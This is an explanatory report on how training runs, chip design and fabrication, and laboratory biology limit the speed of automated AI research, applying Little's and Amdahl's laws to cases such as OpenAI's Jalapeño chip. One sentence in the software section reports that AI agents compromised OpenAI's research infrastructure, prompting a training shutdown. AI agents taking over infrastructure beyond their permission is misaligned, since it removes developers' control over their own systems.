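# How chip fabrication, data-centre construction and laboratory biology limit the speed of automated AI research

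## What does speeding up one step do to a whole research loop?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems for a growing part of the research behind the next systems. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the intellectual work of a human researcher or engineer, such as reading,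 designing, writing code and interpreting results. People or other machines still have to do the physical work, such as etching wafers, pouring concrete and feeding cells.

AI research becomes a feedback loop when AI does research that improves AI, or the hardware it runs on, and the improved AI does the next round. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several such loops. AI might make model training more efficient, design a better chip for existing factories, or develop new tools for making chips. Each improvement takes time, so capability rises in steps, and Ord estimates that one trip round a loop takes anything from seconds to decades. Chan and colleagues separate software loops, in which a company can use the improved system almost at once, from hardware loops, which first require manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*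 (2025) further divides hardware loops into those that produce better chips and those that produce more chips.

This section compares six kinds of loop: training models, designing chips, making those chips, adding chip factories, building data centres, and experimenting on living things. A cell experiment rarely makes an AI system better, but biology is a useful contrast to mathematics and coding, where AI can check its own answers quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that advances in biology may depend on slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

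### Cycle time, throughput and lead time

Two different things can improve when a process gets "faster", and factory engineers keep them apart. Cycle time is the elapsed time for one item or one experiment to pass through a process from start to finish, including any time it spends in transport or waiting. Throughput is the number of items the process finishes per unit of time. The two are linked by Little's law, which Chance and Robinson (2000), in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples*, explain for chip factories:

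throughput = work in process ÷ cycle time

Work in process is the number of items inside a production system at any moment. In one example, an idealised fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) can finish 500 wafers a week. With 500 wafers in the fab, each one takes a week. If there are 1,000, each takes two weeks, and the fab still finishes 500 a week.

The same relation explains why running many experiments at once produces more results per day but doesn't shorten any experiment. If a cell culture needs ten days, one incubator yields a result every ten days, and a hundred incubators yield ten results a day on average. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to choose the next still waits ten days for it, even with a hundred incubators.

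Published speedups often don't distinguish throughput from the time each experiment takes. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would have needed about half a day for each, so the system's throughput was roughly 40 times higher. It finished 86 experiments a day, so if all 16 places stayed full, Little's law implies that each experiment took 16/86 of a day, or about four and a half hours. That is two to three times faster than by hand if "half a day" means twelve hours, but no faster if it means half a working day.

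Computer experiments follow the same rule. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but they do not shorten any single one, as Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that its computing power had also grown a lot. This figure measures throughput, so it does not show whether a researcher with one particular question got the answer any sooner.

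Lead time is the time between committing to something, such as a chip order or a building, and being able to use it. It is usually longer than the cycle time of the manufacturing step it includes, because the buyer also waits for a production slot, shipping and installation. Little's law also applies to construction, and Project Production Institute's *Little's Law* applies it to sequences of engineering, fabrication, delivery and installation. A company that puts up ten buildings at once instead of one will open more buildings per year, but it won't open the first one any sooner.

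### Four kinds of time

Knowing how long a step takes gives little idea of how much AI could shorten it. It helps to sort steps by what takes up the time: thinking, queueing, physical processing, or delivery and permission.

Thinking, which covers reading, designing, coding, analysing and deciding, is the part of the loop that an automated researcher shortens directly. Single tasks can become much faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI agent that took five minutes to do a standard analysis of gene activity, compared with 10 to 12 hours at two specialist facilities.

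Queueing is time in which the work could go ahead but the machine, the computer or the person is busy. Queues grow slowly at first and then very quickly as a machine approaches full use. For a single machine with randomly timed arrivals and a constant processing time, the formula that Chance and Robinson give works out to

average cycle time = processing time × (1 + ρ / (2(1 − ρ)))

where ρ (rho) is the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. At 50% use an item takes 1.5 times its processing time. At 85% it takes 3.8 times, and at 95% it takes 10.5 times. An owner who keeps an expensive machine constantly busy therefore pays in waiting, and fab planners typically leave about 15% of each tool group's time idle for this reason. Spare capacity shortens a queue, and so does anything that makes arrivals and processing times more regular. Priority shortens it for one item at the expense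 of the rest.

Physical processing is the time that the machine, the chemical reaction or the organism itself needs. It includes training runs, because the chips must carry out a long series of calculations, many of which depend on earlier ones. One real-world bottleneck in AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Faster thinking can't speed up a process already under way, though it may lead to a different, quicker one. One automated materials laboratory in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues reportedly cut sintering, the heating of a powder until it fuses, from between two and six hours to ten minutes. But a researcher who wants to know the effect of a treatment after three months has to wait three months.

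The remaining waits are for delivery and permission, and include shipping, permits, ethics approval and connection to the electricity grid. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, according to the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. Applicants can reduce these waits by sending complete paperwork sooner and keeping stock in reserve. Beyond that, the time depends on carriers and authorities, who may not want to go faster.

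Many everyday durations mix these kinds. In one study, peer review of a scientific paper took 17 weeks, while reviewers typically spend about six hours on each review in each round, which is about 0.2% of 17 weeks. Reading instantly would save a reviewer only those six hours, but an AI reviewer that was always available could remove most of the wait for a reviewer, if journals accepted its verdict.

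### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic for combining a fast step with slow ones comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs did housekeeping on data, which seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it by two-thirds. So even if extra processors made everything else instant, the whole job would run only five to seven times faster.

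His paper contains no equation. The usual one, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work that people share with AI agents, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the overall speedup, the old total time divided by the new total time. The accelerated step took up a fraction p of the old total and becomes s times faster. The remaining fraction, (1 − p), takes as long as before. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). With Amdahl's figure of 20% for housekeeping, that limit is 1/0.2, or five.

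A hypothetical research loop takes 100 days: 60 of thinking, 10 of queueing, 25 of physical processing and 5 of delivery. An automated researcher speeds up only the thinking, so p, the share of the original time that is sped up, is 0.6.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking (days) | Everything else (days) | Whole loop (days) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 times faster | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.4 |
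| 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Instant | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |

If all the thinking in this loop were instant and nothing else changed, the loop would still take 40 days. Making the thinking ten times faster saves 54 days, and making it instant saves only six more. After the tenfold speed-up, a laboratory would gain more from a second machine than from a cleverer researcher, if the machine halved the ten-day queue and took a few days off the processing.

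Hebenstreit and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Speeding up the cognitive work 100 times shortens the project to 12.2 months, making it about three times faster. If robots also do the physical work 25 times faster, except for three months set aside for biological processes, the total falls to 3.6 months. The share of the project spent on those biological processes rises from 8% to 83%.

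However, the paper's 24 months of primarily cognitive work include every task except running experiments, even ethics approval and publication, where most of the elapsed time is waiting. If six of those months were really queueing, thinking 100 times faster would leave a total of 18.2 months instead of 12.2. The result depends heavily on how carefully thinking time has been separated from waiting time.

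### When the other steps change

Amdahl's formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but in a working laboratory they can get shorter or longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of that code has become a new bottleneck. The queueing formula suggests that this is because more code is reaching the same number of reviewers, which pushes them towards full load, where waits rise steeply.

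The other steps can also get shorter, because an automated researcher can work on reducing the waits, for example by scheduling machines better or designing a process with fewer stages. Amdahl conceded something similar about sequential computers, where engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another even though it was hard to foresee how. The minimum time a process takes today is a poor forecast of how long it will take after several years of effort to improve it.

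### Rounds and time per round

The formula also covers only one trip round the loop, and research seldom finishes in one. A fuller account is

total time = number of rounds × time per round

If the invented loop needs ten rounds, the project takes 1,000 days. Instant thinking cuts each round to 40 days and the project to 400, the same 2.5-fold speedup as before. But a better researcher may also choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds. If five rounds are enough, the project takes 200 days and the speedup is fivefold, twice the limit that Amdahl's law gives for a single round. Thinking for longer in each round could even shorten the project if it made a later round unnecessary.

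This is probably the most important reason not to read a floor as a cap on the whole project. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* uses an economic model in which AI's acceleration of a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to p and s. Bottlenecks are weaker where good thinking can replace some of the experiments, and stronger where each experiment reveals something nobody could have worked out in advance.

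There is little evidence on the size of this effect. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection for automated laboratories in which active learning, which uses the results so far to pick the most informative next experiment, contributes a factor of 5 to 20, while the robots contribute a factor of 2. The projection is for materials and molecules, and running fewer experiments does not always mean fewer rounds, since some of those experiments could have run side by side.

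Higher throughput can still reduce the number of rounds. A laboratory that can test 50 designs together may learn in one round what would otherwise take several, as long as the designs do not depend on one another's results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* discusses this kind of reasoning alongside Amdahl's law and calls it Gustafson's law, after a 1988 argument that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

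Each round of a feedback loop may make the next one quicker, so the rounds can differ in length. Ord therefore writes the total time as a sum, T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, where each T is the time for one round, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, progress can never be faster than in a loop that runs at that minimum from the start.

Even within that bound, research can still progress quickly if each round brings a large gain. A year has room for three full rounds at 100 days each, or nine at the 40-day floor. If every round doubled the efficiency of AI software, a year would bring an eightfold gain with 100-day rounds and a 512-fold gain with 40-day rounds. If every round added 5%, the gains would be about 16% and 55%.

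## How fast is the loop when the experiment runs entirely on computers?

An experiment on a language model needs chips and electricity, but nobody has to ship a part or wait for a cell to divide. Software research therefore has a faster loop than work that depends on factories, building sites or laboratories, and is a useful baseline for judging those slower loops.

One round starts with an idea for improving a model and ends when researchers begin using the improved model in their own work. In between, according to OpenAI, researchers write tests of the model's performance, build the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a main training run. OpenAI doesn't say how long these steps take, so the figures below come from separate accounts of individual steps.

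| Step | Duration on record | Main kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | No published figure | Thinking |
| Code | About 2 hours for Claude to trace a fault in live training jobs and confirm a fix, against 2 to 3 days for a person (Anthropic, June 2026) | Thinking |
| Small experiment | 1 to 2 days from assignment to results, in one employee's account of a project that Claude did with little help (Anthropic, June 2026) | Thinking and physical processing |
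| Larger test | No published figure | Queueing and physical processing |
| Main training run | 3 months or more from the start of the run to its end (Chan and colleagues, September 2026) | Physical processing |
| Evaluation | No published figure | Physical processing and permission |
| Use in research | Almost immediate once the model is ready (Chan and colleagues, September 2026) | Delivery |

The two short durations are cases that a company picked out to publish, so they probably flatter the AI.

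Coding and small experiments form a short cycle that researchers can repeat many times before committing to a big run. Anthropic tests its models on a small version of this cycle, in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. In May 2025 Anthropic's best model made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 the newer Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

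A more open-ended trial tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Ten agents sharing those hours equally would need a little over three days. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

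The need for permission can also delay a round of software experiments. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

### How much of the work AI already does

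The 26% figure for AI-led research at Anthropic comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and internal messages and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

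Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, with people only supervising. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. IT之家 puts the share led by Claude at less than 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. By either account, the rise to 26% took at most six months.

The 26% index measures work rather than elapsed time, so it can't go straight into Amdahl's formula. If the AI-led work did take up 26% of the time in each round and became instant, a round would run about 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if the tasks it leads were never holding up the rest.

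OpenAI instead measures effort by how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours long, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Running time is a poor guide to output, though, because three agents that spend a day exploring the same dead end still count as three workdays. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were completing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent may need much more or less time than a person for the same task.

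Outsiders can check little of this. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even people who agree on how much faster researchers have become disagree about how much this speeds up progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*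 disputes this estimate, which it interprets as requiring labour to become about 40 times faster, and guesses that five times would be enough.

The two positions are closer than they look. At least in a simple model based on Amdahl's law, the whole dispute comes from a difference of 12 percentage points in labour's share of each round, which nobody has published. If that share is 63%, making labour five times faster doubles the pace. If it is 51%, labour has to become about 40 times faster to double the pace.

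### Why a big training run still takes months

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant time-consuming process in AI research. The length of a run is roughly the amount of calculation it needs divided by the combined speed of its chips. A company could finish sooner by using more chips for the same calculation, but companies have tended to use additional chips to train larger models.

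If a software experiment takes 30 days to prepare and 90 days to run, instant thinking would shorten the round from 120 days to 90, making it only a third faster. Researchers can prepare the next experiment while the current one runs, though.

Chan and colleagues base their figure of three months or more on a July 2025 analysis by Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Emberson and Edelman forecast that training runs for the most advanced models would probably stop getting longer by around 2027. The basic argument for a limit is that a long run is committed to the methods available when it starts, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones.

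A simple calculation shows where the limit might lie. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. For a fixed set of chips and a fixed finishing date, a run of d months then provides

effective compute = d × 2^(−d/4.5)

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, measured here against the methods available on the finishing date. For a fixed finishing date, a longer run adds computing time but starts with older methods. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, effective compute is highest for a run of 4.5/ln 2, or about 6.5 months. A three-month run delivers the same effective compute as a twelve-month run, 79% of the maximum, and occupies the chips for less than half as long as the 6.5-month run.

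The formula leaves out improvements in chips, which favour shorter runs, and the possibility of upgrading the methods partway through, which favours longer ones. If automated research made software efficiency improve five times faster, doubling about every 27 days, the formula would put the best run length at about six weeks. The three-month run is partly a response to the current pace of progress, so it is not a fixed minimum.

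### Ways to avoid waiting for a new run

A company can improve its models without training a new base model each time. It can use post-training, which is further training of an existing model, often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues suggest repeated post-training as a possible way to avoid long runs. Anthropic's releases seem compatible with this. Its best model in November 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, and by June 2026 it had added Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Three training runs of three months or more would be hard to fit into about seven months one after another. But the runs could have overlapped, so the dates alone don't show how much post-training contributed.

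There is better evidence that post-training can matter a lot. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. This correlation doesn't prove that either one caused the change, and reinforcement learning also takes time and chips. Nobody knows how many times a company can improve the same base model before it needs a new one.

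More efficient training can also speed up the loop, because a model then needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. Gains from single discoveries may be small. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%, which would save less than a day in a three-month run. Many such gains add up, but if a company uses the savings to train a more capable model, the run takes as long as before.

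Researchers can also extrapolate from smaller runs, and they already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But an idea's value can depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and relatively small gains when it uses little. A laboratory that judged it only by small experiments might have passed it over.

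### Faster researchers share the same chips

A single small experiment is quick, but a company with many automated researchers would want to run a great many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could produce 20 million researcher-days of work per day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that OpenAI can generate per day by the about 500,000 tokens that an AI agent used in up to eight hours on one set of research tasks. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

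All those researchers would compete for one stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between computing used to run experiments, to run the AI researchers and to train the next model. A shortage in any of the three can slow progress, and moving chips to one use takes them from another.

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. A natural experiment supports this. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers found other uses for most of the chips within days, as one would expect if they already had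 worthwhile experiments waiting.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. A careful researcher might learn from one well-designed experiment what a careless researcher would need ten to learn. But some ideas may need a large test that uses many chips, however carefully it is designed.

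Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies use σ% more computing per worker. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plentiful labour can compensate for scarce computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how useful the other is. At σ = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

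A standard formula turns σ into research effort. With computing K, labour L and equal weight on each, it is

effort = (½K^a + ½L^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps computing at 1 and increases only the labour. The two values of σ are illustrative.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | Unlimited |

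With σ at 0.5, an infinite number of researchers would only double the effort. With σ at 2 there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the real value. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the ratio of research computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and similar sources, and computing prices from the rental rates of AI chips.

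The estimate of σ depends on how research computing is measured. Counting raw calculations gives 2.58, which means labour and computing are strong substitutes. Counting near-frontier experiments, by dividing research computing by the computing used for training, gives −0.10. This second measure assumes that a useful test has to grow along with the models it informs. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

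The disagreement comes from how the price of computing is measured. A unit of calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if it could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on the input that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

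Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant across every company and year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, though not by a statistically clear margin.

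The choice between the two measures also matters more than the precision of either. If small experiments remain informative as models grow, the first measure is more accurate, and automated researchers could make a lot of progress on existing chips. If the necessary experiments grow in step with the models, more efficient software doesn't help by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence on computing mixed for this reason and call for more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), an economic analysis, cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible bottleneck but doesn't include it in its model.

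If computing is the constraint, slower growth in computing could delay AI progress by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends only on computing for experiments. They measure AI progress by a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. In their model, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if computing kept growing at its past rate.

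Those dates may already be too late. The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about four months. Strict proportionality would hold only if the growth of computing had sped up by a similar factor. The assumption that labour never limits progress also rules out the case in which automated researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

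Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much time-intensive processes could hold back progress, and it is unclear how much post-training and more efficient training can reduce the wait. More chips would ease the shortage of computing power, and a company could choose to use them to shorten a training run. But getting more chips depends on the slower loops of chip design, manufacturing and construction.

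## How long does it take to design an AI chip, and how much of that has AI removed?

Better chips would ease the shortage of computing power, but engineers have to design them before a factory can make them. Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market usually takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The paper comes from Verkor, a start-up that builds AI agents for chip design and so benefits if the usual process looks slow, but other estimates are similar. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls 18 to 24 months fast for an advanced AI chip, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years as normal.

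These estimates don't all end at the same point. Futurum Group and HotHardware count from concept to tape-out, when designers release a finished chip design for manufacture. Verkor's March paper gives 18 to 36 months to reach the market, but its follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), gives the same range to reach tape-out. A chip can take more than a year to get from tape-out to the market.

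### From architecture to volume production

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many calculating units the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move between them. They then write code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), that specifies what each part of the chip does at every tick of its clock.

Verification is the search for mistakes in that code. Engineers simulate the chip, run test programs on the simulation and compare the results with a trusted reference model. When they differ, someone has to trace the fault through simulation records that can fill hundreds of gigabytes, correct the code and run the tests again. Verification often accounts for more than half of total spending, according to Krishna and colleagues. Its share of the elapsed time is harder to state because verification overlaps with the other steps.

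Chip companies spend this much because they can't repair a faulty circuit with a software update. They have to make new masks, the stencils that print each layer of the chip, and put new wafers through the fab. Krishna and colleagues use an estimate of more than $30 million for a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip.

Physical layout turns the code into a map of the chip. Software converts the logic into a network of gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. If a signal would arrive too late for the next clock tick, engineers adjust the layout or go back and change the logic, though changing the logic may introduce new bugs. Verkor considers a logic change just before tape-out the most expensive and painful part of the process. Sign-off, the last set of checks before tape-out, covers timing, power and whether the fab can make the layout.

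The fab takes months to make the first chips, because each wafer goes through a long series of steps and waits between many of them. This first version is normally called the A0 stepping. During bring-up, engineers switch on the A0 chips, look for faults and get software running. They may then revise the design and send a B0 stepping through the fab. Before the company can sell or use the chip in volume, it also has to test the chip's reliability, and the production line has to ramp up to full output.

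Before tape-out, most of the work is thinking, though simulations and layout runs are physical processing, as training runs are, and engineers may have to wait for servers. After tape-out, physical processing and waiting take up most of the time, although bring-up still involves a lot of thinking.

### Jalapeño's calendar

The best-documented fast design is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled on 24 June 2026. It is an inference chip, which runs finished models rather than training new ones. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

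At the launch, OpenAI (2026) said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. A summary line in the same announcement misleadingly describes the nine months as "from design to production", when volume production was still a long way off.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a longer figure of about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August, explains most of the difference. OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024, and its nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, which means the RTL work began in about February 2025. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's leaves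 out the hiring and the early work on the architecture.

The table puts the whole calendar together. The dates marked "about" come from counting backwards.

| Date | Event | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| About July 2024 | Hiring of the design team begins | −16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | Bring-up begins | +6 |
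| August 2026 | First detailed results, with B0 in the fab | +9 |
| December 2026 | Planned start of deployment | +13 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production | +25 |

The start of bring-up is the least certain date. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had spent only three months on bring-up before the August results, which implies that it had working silicon from about May. But the timeline that ServeTheHome saw at the conference shows Codex, OpenAI's coding system, running on the chip in early 2026. Perhaps a few samples arrived earlier and the three months refer to the main effort. If so, the wait from tape-out to first silicon was shorter than six months.

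OpenAI doesn't seem to have deployed Jalapeño at scale yet. According to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published on 25 August, the company was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start deployment by the end of the year. It expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Hertz's *Meet Jalapeño* (2026) quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describing late 2026 more modestly as "small prototype development", with "full tilt" output in the first half of 2028. Shan and colleagues expected OpenAI to keep gathering reliability data with data-centre partners through January 2027.

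In early December OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*. This would be the chips' first large-scale installation, and the site's two buildings are still at the planning stage, according to *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI could still meet its December target with a small installation elsewhere, but there was no public sign by 5 December that it had done so.

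### What instant design would save

Even if an automated researcher could design the next Jalapeño instantly, the chip would still need the 13 months between tape-out and first deployment. By Amdahl's law, this limits the overall speedup, and the limit depends on which start and end points are used to measure the total time.

| Start | End | Total (months) | With instant design (months) | Speedup |
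|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL, February 2025 | First deployment, December 2026 | 22 | 13 | 1.7 |
| First RTL, February 2025 | Volume, December 2027 | 34 | 25 | 1.4 |
| First hiring, July 2024 | First deployment, December 2026 | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| First hiring, July 2024 | Volume, December 2027 | 41 | 25 | 1.6 |

The gain from first RTL to volume production is 1.36 times before rounding. Volume production is the more useful end point for a feedback loop, because a few racks of chips add little to a company's computing power. The rows that start with hiring apply to a company designing its first chip. An established team doesn't need to recruit from scratch, and neither would a company whose chip designers are AI systems.

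The calculation overstates the time spent thinking by counting all nine months. Some of that time went on simulations and layout runs that would have taken just as long with a faster designer, and neither company has published how much. But bring-up also involves thinking. If its three months disappeared as well, and nothing else caused delays, the time from first RTL to deployment would fall from 22 months to ten, again a speedup of 2.2.

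The time between tape-out and deployment can also vary a lot between companies. Nvidia taped out the packaged design of its Rubin chip in October 2025, a month before OpenAI taped out its own chip, and Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026. OpenAI had only engineering samples then. This was OpenAI's first chip, whereas Nvidia has decades of experience, so a second OpenAI chip might go from tape-out to deployment faster, whether people or AI design it.

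### How much AI has already removed

The nine months already include AI's help, and no one designed a second Jalapeño without it, so there is little direct evidence of how long the same team would otherwise have needed. The best available substitute is to compare Jalapeño with the industry's usual design times, provided that both are measured from the concept. Jalapeño took about 12 months from architecture concept to tape-out, compared with the 18 to 24 months that Futurum Group considers fast, which is a saving of about six to 12 months. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) supports the upper end of that range, reporting that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

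The speedup is smaller over the whole process from concept to deployment. Jalapeño is planned to take about 25 months. With a normal design stage of 18 to 24 months and the same 13 months afterwards, it would have taken 31 to 37 months. Even if AI accounts for all the time saved, the whole process is only 1.2 to 1.5 times faster than normal.

It almost certainly doesn't. OpenAI attributes the speed to its own AI models, to designing hardware and software together, and to Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Futurum Group points to the packaging methods that Broadcom had spent a decade developing, and doubts that a company without such a partner could do the same. Shan and colleagues think that money and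 a willingness to make pragmatic design choices also helped, but they still take the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the size of the effect "was very surprising to us".

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, gives the most specific account of how AI saved time. Futurum Group quotes him as saying that his engineers run hundreds of agents overnight to work on verification, timing and circuit size. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of each failure, adjust the design tools' settings and try again. Without them, an engineer would find the failure in the morning, make a change and wait for another run. The agents can't make each simulation faster, but they save time by starting the next one during the night.

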